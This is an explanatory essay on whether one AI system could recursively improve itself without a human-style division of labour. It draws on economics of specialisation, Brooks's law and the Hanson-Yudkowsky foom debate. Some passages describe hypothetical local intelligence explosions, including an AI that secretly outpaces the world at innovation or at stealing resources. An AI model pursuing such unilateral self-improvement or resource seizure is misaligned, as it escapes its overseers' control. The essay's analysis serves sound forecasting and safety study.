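# Can one AI system improve itself without a human-style division of labour?

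## What the question is and what improving an AI system involves

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI, and the improved system then does the next round better or faster. Writers on the subject often picture a single system doing all of this. Human engineers, however, build aircraft, microprocessors and AI systems by dividing the labour among specialists, none of whom could do the whole job. It is therefore an open question whether one AI system could repeatedly redesign itself without such a division.

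Forecasters care about this question because the answer bears on how fast AI could advance. Contributors have to divide the work, wait for one another and combine the results, and a system that could skip all this might improve faster than any human organisation. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an extreme example, a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and grows without limit as the time approaches 18 months. Thorstad thinks the case for such growth is weak.

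The answer also bears on where the advance would happen. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a contrast that the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2018 between "a breakthrough within a small group" and an acceleration spread across a large firm or the broader economy. The spread-out version looks more likely if improving AI takes thousands of contributors at many companies. If one system is enough, its owner might get far ahead of everyone else, a possibility at the centre of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives one reason to take it seriously: faster progress widens the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

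In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, brought the subject into the news with *When AI builds itself*, which defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company wrote that nobody had reached this point and that it was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Scientific American covered this under the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

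### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

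Good's definition compares an ultraintelligent machine with "any man", but no individual designs a modern computer alone. By definition, the machine would have all the skills of the workforce, since it would outdo every chip designer at chip design and every programmer at programming. But the definition doesn't specify how long one such machine would need for work that occupies a thousand people, or whether it could keep a whole project in view at once. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, describes ultraintelligent machines, in the plural, designing all the later ones. Good also thought that such a machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", according to the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He was referring to circuits working side by side inside one machine, as neurons do inside one brain, not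 to several workers with separate jobs.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later called the machine that starts the process a "seed AI". He dates the term to 1998 in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The table of contents of his *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he posted online in September 1998, lists sections on seed AIs and "domain modules", so even this early sketch of a lone self-improver had separate parts inside it.

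*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three ways a program can change itself. Self-modification changes how its code looks without making it any better, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Self-improvement tunes the program but leaves its basic method alone. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to improve its ability to improve itself. Yampolskiy gives an example that falls short of this, in which a program that speeds up other programs is run on its own source code. It might gain 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, and after a few more passes it gains nothing. An intelligence explosion requires a further assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the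 capacity to design intelligent systems.

Writers also differ over how much of the work people may still do. Under Anthropic's definition, they do none. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whom Cunningham quotes, describes both a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories see a compounding speedup in their own productivity. The looser definitions already include a division of labour between people and AI, so evidence that the prosaic version is under way does little to show whether a system could improve itself without one.

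### What counts as one system

"One system" can mean one agent, copies of one model, or one project, and the answer may change with the meaning.

One agent is a single running process that has one working memory and does the steps itself. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a test that a single agent can take. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of checks confirms. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

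Copies of one model are separate running instances of the same trained model, and they may divide work among themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of agents, all running the same Claude model, worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other over 800 cumulative hours of work.

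"One project" means an organisation's AI, computers and staff, as distinct from the rest of the world economy. Anthropic is an example. Claude writes most of its code, while people choose the goals and review the output. Such a project could outpace the rest of the world and still have an elaborate internal division of labour.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky writes that it matters little whether one imagines "a hundred agents or a single agency", provided that the whole behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way as seen from outside. That may well be right for someone worried about what the system does to the world. But the difference matters for how the work gets done, because a hundred agents, unlike one, have to split tasks and pass on results, which takes time and introduces errors.

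Definitions of AI that automates research differ on whether it must consist of many agents. In a 2021 passage that Cunningham reprints, the writer Holden Karnofsky says his term for AI that automates science covers "either a single system or a collection of systems". A December 2025 definition of the "superhuman AI researcher", in the same list, requires many agents with varied expertise, so a forecast of when that system will arrive is a forecast about such a group. Under this definition, the AI must do the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and with 30 times more agents, and its expertise must be diverse enough to do the same, on average, for other top researchers with complementary skills.

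### How developers make a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them or more. Developers start with random weights, feed the network a stretch of text, compare its prediction with what actually came next, and slightly adjust every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. Then they train the model further on examples of good answers, and on tasks where a person or a program can score the attempt, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After that, they usually freeze the weights and release the model.

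By itself, the model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a simple scaffold that the UK AI Security Institute ships with Inspect, its open-source software for testing models. The model reasons about its task and issues a command, the scaffold runs the command in a sealed-off part of the computer, and the output goes back to the model, which reasons again. The accumulated text, up to a length limit, serves as the agent's working memory.

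The same paper represents the whole system as a pair, S = (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the changeable code around them: prompts, tools, retrieval of stored information, checking programs, and the orchestration that controls what runs when. Because W is only a file of numbers, a company can load it on as many machines as it can afford and run thousands of copies without further training.

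### The jobs that go into a better one

Anthropic sorts the work of building a leading model into engineering, which is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, and research, which is deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. That division starts from computers that already exist. With the hardware included, a rough list would be:

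- Gathering data: finding, cleaning and selecting text, and constructing practice tasks with scores attached.
- Designing the architecture: deciding what kind of network to train, how large, and how its parts connect.
- Writing training code: the programs that adjust the weights, spread over thousands of chips that have to stay in step.
- Running experiments: trying ideas on small models before spending money on a large one.
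- Evaluation: measuring whether the new system is really better, and whether it is safe to use.
- Operating the computers: keeping a very large installation running, powered and cooled, and restarting what fails.
- Designing and making chips: the processors themselves, and the factories that produce them.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card, quoted in Willison (2026), likewise gives examples of frontier model development that range from initial training pipelines to distributed infrastructure and specialised chip design.

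How many of these jobs a self-improving system must do depends on how deep its changes go. The shallowest changes are to the scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists better prompts, better memory, better tool management and redesign of the whole scaffold. These changes require ordinary programming, experiments and evaluation, plus enough computing power to run the agent on test problems. They don't require gathering training data, devising an architecture or making a chip. Several of the self-modifying agents that *SIA* (2026) discusses rewrite their own code but leave the underlying model unchanged.

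Editing the scaffold may improve an agent only up to a limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* assumes that, for any given weights W, the quality of the agent's work with scaffold C, V(W, C), has a ceiling V\*(W), so that V(W, C) ≤ V\*(W) for every C the model can construct. Editing C then moves the agent towards the ceiling, but only a change to the weights or the architecture raises it. The paper describes the ceiling only as plausible, and it warns that frozen weights alone do not show that gains will soon level off. A model may continue for a long time to widen the range of scaffolds it can build.

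Changes to the weights and the training method are more fundamental. *SIA* combines scaffold edits with further training of an existing model, which requires practice data, training code, evaluation and a lot of computing, but not a new architecture. Building a successor from scratch requires every job on the list except making the chips, all at full scale.

Hardware is the deepest level. A system that improved its own hardware would need to design chips, get them made, and then adapt its training code to them. Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory as recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself, but he would count engineering a faster type of memory. An AI could do design work on a computer, but manufacture needs factories, materials and electricity. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and power grid expansion among the things that could hold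 back AI progress however intelligent the models become.

Depth also affects speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one system to the next, shrinks rapidly towards zero. An agent can edit its scaffold in minutes, while training a large model takes weeks or months, and a new chip takes years to get from first design to volume production. A system need not work at every depth in every round, but a process that depended on new chips each time would be slow, largely regardless of who designed them.

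### Many kinds of work and many workers

The list of jobs supports the claim that improving AI takes many kinds of work. People often confuse this with the claim that it takes a team of separate workers, which the list doesn't establish.

The number of kinds of work and the number of workers can vary independently. A single agent speeding up a piece of training code does several kinds of work in turn, as it plans, programs, measures and interprets. Anthropic's parallel agents show that a group of identical copies can also all do the same kind of work on different ideas, in which case the gain comes from having more workers rather than from specialisation.

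Even if improving an AI system takes many kinds of work, it takes many workers only if some further premise holds. One possible premise is that no single worker can learn all the skills. This is plainly true of people, but a language model has trained on text from nearly every field, and Yampolskiy includes expert knowledge of all the sciences in his list of advantages that people believe AI will have over human programmers. Still, reading about chip-making may not be enough to do it. Another possible premise is that one worker could have the skills but not the time. An agent that does everything in sequence cannot watch a failing training run while it writes the next experiment. Copying the agent would fix that but turn one worker into many, though the copies would not need the years of separate schooling that human specialists do. Making chips is also difficult because it requires particular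 factories and machines, most of which belong to companies outside any AI project. An agent with every relevant skill would still have to buy from those companies or build its own facilities.

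## Why people divide complex engineering among specialists

Engineers divide their work because people get better at a job by concentrating on it, and because nobody has time to learn every job. Coordination takes time and introduces errors, since engineers have to divide the work, pass on information and join the results. Some teams of inventors have grown enormously, but small groups have also done things that large ones rarely do.

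### Pins and pencils

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the division of labour, and his first example was pin-making. In his account, reproduced in Econlib's *Of the Division of Labor*, one man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, a fourth sharpens it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith had seen a workshop where ten men did all this, some of them taking two or three operations each. Together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 per man. Smith estimated that a man working alone without training in the trade could hardly make one pin a day, and certainly not twenty. On these figures, the division of labour multiplied output per man by at least 240.

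Some of this gain comes from simply learning the trade, because Smith compares ten experienced men with a novice who doesn't know the machinery. His figures for nails are more informative. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, one who made them as a sideline could make 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. Full-time practice therefore more than doubled the output of part-time practice. But each boy made the whole nail himself, from blowing the bellows to forging the head, so he was specialised without being part of a team.

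Adam Smith attributed the gain from dividing work to three causes. A worker who repeats one operation all his life becomes quick at it. He also loses no time changing tools and places, or sauntering, which Smith thought workers did whenever they changed jobs. And because his whole attention is on one operation, he is more likely to invent a machine for it. Smith's example is a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine as the piston rose and fell. He tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the machine, which then worked the valve while he played with his friends. All three causes depend on how people learn and pay attention, so they may not hold for software.

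Some work is hard to divide among specialists. Smith noticed that the man who ploughed a field often also sowed it and reaped the corn, because these jobs come at different seasons and none of them could keep a man busy all year. His ten pin-makers could all work at the same time only because the workshop had pins at every stage of completion. Engineers designing a single new machine can work at the same time only if they can work on its parts separately.

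The pin workshop divided labour within one project. *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) describes how much a project also depends on people outside it. Leonard Read, who had founded an organisation that promotes free markets, wrote the essay in the voice of a pencil. According to Read, no single person on earth knows how to make a pencil, although American factories were producing about one and a half billion a year. Mises Wiki's entry on the essay lists materials such as cedar, graphite, lacquer, wax and glue, and people such as the factory sweeper and the lighthouse keeper who guides a shipment into port. Read also counts everyone who made the wagons, track, engines and communication systems of the railway that carries the cedar logs to a mill in San Leandro, California, and the thousands who had a hand in the loggers' coffee.

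Read was defending free markets, and his way of counting would give almost any product thousands of makers. Even if he is right that nobody has learned every trade that goes into a pencil, it doesn't follow that nobody could. Someone who did learn them all would still need a forest, a graphite mine and a railway. The essay is more convincing about how little the people in a pencil factory need to know. They can buy slats from people who understand wood, so they need to know the slats' price and quality but almost nothing about running a sawmill.

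### Gains set against coordination cost

Smith thought the size of the market limits how finely people divide work, since a small trade can't keep a narrow specialist busy. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, point out a problem with this in Smith's own example of pin-making. England had several pin factories, so if market size were the only limit, their owners could have merged them and divided the work more finely. One explanation is that the extra coordination would have cost more than merging gained. Becker and Murphy think coordination costs set the limit more often than market size does.

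Most paediatricians, for example, treat most childhood diseases, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would otherwise have to visit several specialists to find out. A paediatrician who treated only one disease would learn more about it, and narrower specialists do exist for liver disease and cancer, where there is much more to know.

In Becker and Murphy's model, a product requires very many tasks, and a shortfall in any one of them holds back the whole. Each member of a team of n people takes on 1/n of the tasks. The workers start out identical and come to differ only through training and practice. Becker and Murphy think this is how people acquire most of their comparative advantage, which is the ability to make something while giving up less of other goods than someone else would.

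A worker with fewer tasks has more time for each one and can spend part of it learning the task. Since learning makes every working hour more productive, doubling the time for a task more than doubles the output. In the model's main example, output on a task is proportional to T^(1+θ), where T is the time one worker has for it and θ measures how much learning raises productivity. If a team of n people divides the tasks equally, each member has n times as long for each task as a person working alone. The team's output is therefore proportional to n^(1+θ), and its output per person to n^θ. If θ is zero, learning brings no benefit, and a hundred people produce a hundred times as much as one.

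Against this benefit, Becker and Murphy set a coordination cost per head that rises with the size of the team. Some of it comes from conflicting interests: people shirk when they get only a small share of the result, and they can hold out for better terms when nobody else can finish without them. Misleading messages and badly timed work add to it. Net output per head is then

y = B(H, n) − C(n),

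where B is the benefit, C is the coordination cost, and H is the general knowledge that the workers have. It pays to add another member for as long as this raises B by more than it raises C.

An example with invented numbers shows how the balance works. Suppose that θ is one half, so that output per head rises with the square root of team size, and that

y = 10√n − 0.5n.

Adding one member to a team of n raises each person's output by about 5/√n, but each person also loses another 0.5 of output to coordination. The gain and loss are equal when √n = 10, so net output per person is highest, at 50, in a team of 100.

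| Team size | Output per head | Coordination cost per head | Net output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 225 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Someone working alone has a net output of 9.5, less than a fifth of the net output per person in the best team. In teams of more than 100, people are even more specialised and more productive at their own tasks, but the effort of combining their work grows faster. In a team of 400, coordination uses up everything the team produces.

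Greater knowledge increases the best team size, because it makes specialised training more worthwhile. If new knowledge raises the 10 in the formula to 12, the best team size grows from 100 members to 144, and net output per head rises from 50 to 72. The new knowledge makes each worker 20 per cent more productive in a team of fixed size, but net output per head rises by 44 per cent once the team has grown to 144.

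Becker and Murphy use this effect to explain the spread of specialised professions. British civil engineers founded a professional body in 1818, mechanical engineers in 1847, electrical engineers in 1871 and automobile engineers in 1906. Probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent of American physicians by the late twentieth.

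But if learning brought no gain, output per head in the example would stay at 10 whatever the team's size. Any loss from coordination would then make one the best team size, with each worker making the whole product. So the model explains why people gain from dividing their work, but it assumes that each person has to spend time learning each task.

### The burden of knowledge

Becker and Murphy also assume that a person can take in only a limited amount, and that specialisation partly overcomes this limit. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) built a theory of invention on the same limit. He writes that to stand on the shoulders of giants, "one must first climb up their backs". As knowledge accumulates, a person must learn more before reaching the frontier of a field, and this growing amount is the burden of knowledge. Inventors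 can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less of their lives for inventing, or by learning a narrower subject, which often forces them to work with others.

Jones illustrates the second response with the microprocessor. The researcher Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor joined him in developing it, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to the history Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who did.

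Jones used records of 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 to test whether inventors in general had become more specialised. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in each of 36 technical categories. He then looked up inventors' birth dates on a public website and found unique matches for about 56,000 of them. Among those who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

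Specialisation was harder to measure, since patents don't list what their inventors know. Jones measured how often inventors who worked alone switched technical class between consecutive patents. He compared only patents filed within three years of each other, because the records covered less time for later inventors, which would otherwise have made them look more specialised than they were. The tendency to switch fell by about 6 per cent per decade.

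These trends alone don't prove that a growing burden of knowledge was the cause. Telephone calls and travel also became cheaper, and in Becker and Murphy's model a fall in coordination costs makes teams larger too. Jones's better test compares fields in the same period. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their solo inventors switched fields less. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Cheaper communication can't easily explain these differences, because it was available in every field.

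Age didn't follow the same pattern. Inventors made their first patented invention at about 29 whether they worked on drugs or furniture, although there is presumably far more to learn about drugs. Jones explains this through people's choice of career. In his model, the cost of an education depends on b × D, where D is the depth of knowledge in a field and b is how broadly the inventor learns it. People would crowd into any field that paid more for the same education, so incomes even out across fields, and so does the amount of education people are willing to undertake. If one field is twice as deep as another, its inventors learn it half as broadly and rely on colleagues for the rest.

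The measures are approximate. A patent doesn't record how much each inventor contributed, and Jones's sample of birth dates isn't random. But the same pattern appears over time and between fields, so the burden of knowledge is a good explanation of why human inventors form teams.

The patent evidence is a weaker guide to how other minds would have to work. Jones begins from the fact that people are born knowing little, absorb information at a limited rate, and can't transfer knowledge the way they transfer property. Every inventor in the patent records had these limits, so the data can't show how inventors without such limits would work. A company can copy an AI model's weights, which nobody could do with Faggin's knowledge.

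### How many people recent technology takes

Academic research has moved in the same direction as patents. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Costly shared equipment can't be the whole reason, since even in mathematics the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent. Team papers also attract more citations than solo papers. In science and engineering they received 1.7 times as many in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. In the 1950s the most cited papers tended to come from people working alone, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Some of the growth in teams may reflect a greater readiness to list junior colleagues as authors, but that wouldn't obviously make the papers more influential.

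Steady progress in computer chips has required more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) treat long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They estimate that doubling the density of a chip at the rate Moore's law describes takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much. Productivity fell this far even though chip-makers such as Intel design new chips on computers that run on earlier ones.

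The figure measures only how much research the doubling takes, so in principle the extra effort could come from many more specialists or from one worker who thinks many times faster. It also doesn't show why the work has become harder. The burden of knowledge may be responsible, but engineers may also have made the easiest improvements first, and Benjamin Jones notes that the two have similar effects on growth.

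Many companies divide the work of building the machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of these extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but it relies on the knowledge and factories of thousands of suppliers. A powerful laser from the German company Trumpf strikes tiny droplets of molten tin, which then give off ultraviolet light of a very short wavelength. Ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so mirrors from another German company, Zeiss, direct it onto the silicon. Trumpf and Zeiss both spent years developing these parts.

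AI developers now work in very large groups too. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 contributors. The list probably includes many people whose help was small or indirect, so it is better evidence of how a large company gives credit than of how many people the work needed. There is no comparison showing whether a group of fifty could have built the same models with the same computers.

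### When more people slow the work down

Large groups can also hinder their own work. Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, a 1960s IBM operating system, and drew on the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification, according to a passage quoted on the website akos.ma, and the law concerns only projects that are already late. Newcomers can't contribute much until they understand the project. According to a summary of the programmer Martin Fowler's note on the law, they have to be trained by the most experienced people, who would otherwise be getting the work done.

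Communication overhead rises as well. If everyone in a team of n has to talk to everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 channels between them, because each person has n − 1 colleagues and each channel joins two people. Ten people have 45 channels, and 100 people have 4,950. According to the entry on *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the expected benefit grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the overhead of communicating and merging their work grows with the square of that number. The overhead in the invented example above grows the same way. At 0.5n units per person, it comes to 0.5n² for the whole team, so a team of 100 has a total overhead of 5,000 units, or about one unit per channel.

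Managers can avoid most of these channels. If the 100 people form ten groups of ten, and only the leaders talk across groups, the number falls to 495, with 45 channels inside each group and 45 among the leaders. This works well if each group can do its part without knowing much about the others. But if a change to one part affects the rest, information about it has to pass through the leaders and may arrive late or inaccurate.

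Brooks also described a limit that adding people can't overcome. Bearing a child takes nine months however many women a manager assigns to it, and the length of a project depends on which steps have to follow one another. If engineers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, extra colleagues have to wait too. The dexterity Smith described and the long education Jones described reflect the limits of human hands and lifetimes, but a chain of dependent steps would delay any kind of worker.

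Team size also seems to affect what kind of work people produce. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Smaller teams tended to disrupt a field with new ideas, while larger ones tended to develop ideas that already existed. The researchers measured disruption by checking whether later authors cited a work alone or together with the sources it had drawn on. AcaWiki, a site of paper summaries, gives the formula as

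D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ),

where nᵢ is the number of later works that cite the paper but not its sources, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the sources. If these are 60, 20 and 20, then D is 0.4. A paper scores 1 if every later work cites it alone, as if readers no longer had any use for what came before.

John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, noted in The Conversation that the effect appears even in teams of one to ten people. He thinks small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. People may also form small teams for speculative ideas and large ones for established ideas, in which case team size doesn't cause the difference. The result is compatible with teams' papers being cited more, since a paper that develops someone else's idea can be very influential.

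In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans recommends that funders support many "smaller and largely disconnected efforts" and expect most of them to fail. This isn't an argument for leaving the work to one person, since such a programme could employ as many people as one big project and would just give them less to coordinate.

Eight researchers wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models. They trained their largest model in three and a half days on only eight graphics processors, but they still divided the work. According to a footnote, one of them proposed replacing the usual kind of network with self-attention, a way for a model to relate each word to the others in a passage. Two others designed and built the first such models, and another two spent many long days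 on the software for the group's experiments. All eight also relied on processors that Nvidia had designed and on collections of translated sentences that other people had compiled.

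## Could one project outpace the rest of the economy?

A small team invented the transformer using other people's chips and data. In a local intelligence explosion, a similarly small project would build an AI that quickly became more capable than the rest of the world combined, including the project's own suppliers. People who discuss the idea often call it "foom".

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could outpace the rest of the economy, while Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that one probably will. They debated the question in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. The book of their debate begins with a post by Hanson about companies that make tools. In the post, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. This aid can be circular, as when lathes cut the parts for better lathes. Economies have improved themselves in this way for centuries,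 so the dispute is about whether one project could keep most of the benefit to itself.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage in which Hanson describes the scenario in more detail. A small team and its AI discover a big improvement in the design of AI systems and keep it secret. This discovery leads them to several related ones, and within days to months the AI is better than everyone else put together at innovation, stealing resources, or some mixture of the two.

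The claim that one project could outpace the rest of the economy concerns the project as a whole, however it divides its work. One agent might be able to do every job involved in improving itself, but so slowly that the rest of the economy stayed ahead of it.

### Hanson's argument from modules

Hanson restated his objection in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a project whose AI starts out less capable than one adult with ordinary tools. At some point it passes a "crossover", after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than others' work does, and it goes on to match all of humanity. Bostrom thinks the takeoff is more likely to take minutes, days, months or years than decades. Hanson asks how one project could improve software so much faster than everyone else trying to do the same.

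Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across many different mental tasks. He thinks the brain performs these tasks with many specialised modules that evolution has refined. Most tasks draw on many modules, so people who do well at one task tend to do well at others, even if no single ability underlies them all. If he is right, there is no single part of a mind that an engineer could improve to raise its overall intelligence.

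Software also consists of modules, and programmers improve it by refining them, adding to them and combining them in new ways. The work is slow because code that runs well in one setting often fails in a slightly different one. Much new code is therefore a variation on existing code.

A system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To be far better than the rest of the world at innovation in general, it would need far better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thinks a project on the scale of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly that many. He also doesn't think a project could get round this by specialising in innovation itself, because to be much better at learning in general, it would have to be better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

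While one project improves its modules, everyone else is improving theirs too, and selling many of the results. Better software makes it easier to write more software, both inside the project and outside it. Suppose that a project has a thousandth of the world's capacity for innovation, and that everyone else's capacity grows by half in a year. If the project's capacity grows at the same rate, it will still be only a thousandth of the world's at the end of the year. To match everyone else's by then, it would have to grow about 1,500-fold.

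A project could keep its discoveries secret so that others can't build on them. Hanson replies that by isolating itself, the project would also give up the revenue it needs to grow. This is less of a problem for today's AI companies, which sell access to a model without releasing its weights or explaining how they trained it. Their customers and rivals can still learn something from the model's answers.

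Hanson illustrates all this with industry, which needed thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places and run by thousands of people. If people in the year 1000 had known that something called "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal, they might have pictured a blacksmith forging it by himself and waving it about in the city square while everyone bowed down.

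The comparison explains Hanson's view well, but supports it only if intelligence resembles industry more than it resembles a single invention. Some inventions achieve a lot by using things that already exist. The shipping container made trade much cheaper by treating the box, rather than the cargo inside it, as the unit of transport, and it used existing ships, lorries and ports. Even so, ports and shipping companies worldwide had to adopt it.

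Hanson's *Age of Em*, the source of Muehlhauser's passage, gives fifteen reasons against a local explosion. One is that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall design has mattered only modestly to its performance. Another is that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. Hanson also denies that most research progress comes from a few geniuses. A reader complained on Muehlhauser's page that the works Hanson cites often make a weaker case than his assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

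### Improvements that stay inside one system

Yudkowsky thinks architecture, the basic design of a mind, matters far more than Hanson allows. Humans outcompete species that have lived in the same places for millions of years longer, and he attributes this to the design of the human brain. In the debate he guessed that about ten deep insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and perhaps only one or two important ones. A project that found them wouldn't have to improve thousands of modules one at a time.

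He also doubts that improvements would spread. An AI that rewrites its own code makes changes that fit that code, and adapting them for sale to an AI with a different design would be much harder. What the AIs learn might be hard to exchange too. If two AIs with the same design each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further knowledge on that concept. One AI might then be unable to interpret the other's knowledge. Each system's improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would therefore stay within that system. If this is right, feedback is stronger inside a project than outside it.

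Hanson expected AI designs to become more alike. New technologies tend to begin with many designs, as when some early cars ran on steam, and then settle on a few that work. Standard designs also make it easier to share parts. He accepted that big insights occur, but thought they were rare compared with small ones.

Hanson has turned out to be largely right about standardisation. Most leading language models use the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. Developers also join networks together, for example by connecting one that processes images to a language model. A published method can therefore benefit a whole industry within months.

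Yudkowsky's point about learned content has held up better. Engineers can usefully average the weights of two models that come from the same partly trained network, but they can't readily do this with language models that different companies have trained from scratch. One model can learn from another's outputs, but developers mostly train each new generation from scratch instead of adding to the old one. A project that kept its training methods secret could still prevent others from copying much of its work.

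Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated how much computing AI would need. He estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of that year, or maybe even of 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. The methods that succeeded used enormous amounts of computing. AlexNet, the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, was a large network trained on graphics processors. Over the next eight years, the computing used for the biggest training runs doubled about every six months. Some undiscovered algorithm may need far less, but so far a project that wanted to lead has had to buy chips on a large scale.

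Hanson's account of modules also fits poorly with later progress in AI. He thought well of Cyc, a long-running project whose staff enter facts about the world by hand, while Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance. Language models have since far surpassed it. Their architecture is fairly simple and uniform, yet a single round of training improves their chemistry, programming and translation together, without anyone having to redesign a separate module for each.

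So the training process may be the one place to improve intelligence after all. But a language model gets its breadth from text that millions of people wrote, which supports Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that an AI can do without such knowledge. In 2017 it learned to play the board game Go better than any person without studying any human games. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponent does, did start from human games.

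Together, these results weaken Hanson's claim that a project would need thousands of separate innovations. They don't show that a small project could do without chips and data from the rest of the world.

### Whether to make upgrades or buy them

The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI would do better to earn money and buy its upgrades than to make them itself. He made this argument in *Engineering Utopia*, a 2008 workshop paper for the AGI-08 conference, and repeated it the next year in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*.

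Hall estimated that 1 per cent of Americans were scientists or engineers, and that 1 per cent of those, about 30,000 people, worked in fields related to cognitive science. He assumed that together they improved AI as fast as chips improved under Moore's law, or about 60 per cent a year. If each person contributed equally, a single researcher working alone would improve AI by only about 0.002 per cent a year.

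An AI with the abilities of one human researcher would do no better. Hall concluded that it should hire itself out as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. This conclusion holds even if his estimates are badly wrong. If the field needed only 300 researchers to progress at the same rate, a lone AI would improve itself by 0.2 per cent a year, still far less than it could gain by buying what the rest of the field produced.

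The AI would break even when it was large enough to match the whole field's progress on its own. But Hall thought it would never get there, because the field would be growing too. Once AI workers cost less than people, every company would hire them. In his example, an AI may get better at making chips, but Intel will too.

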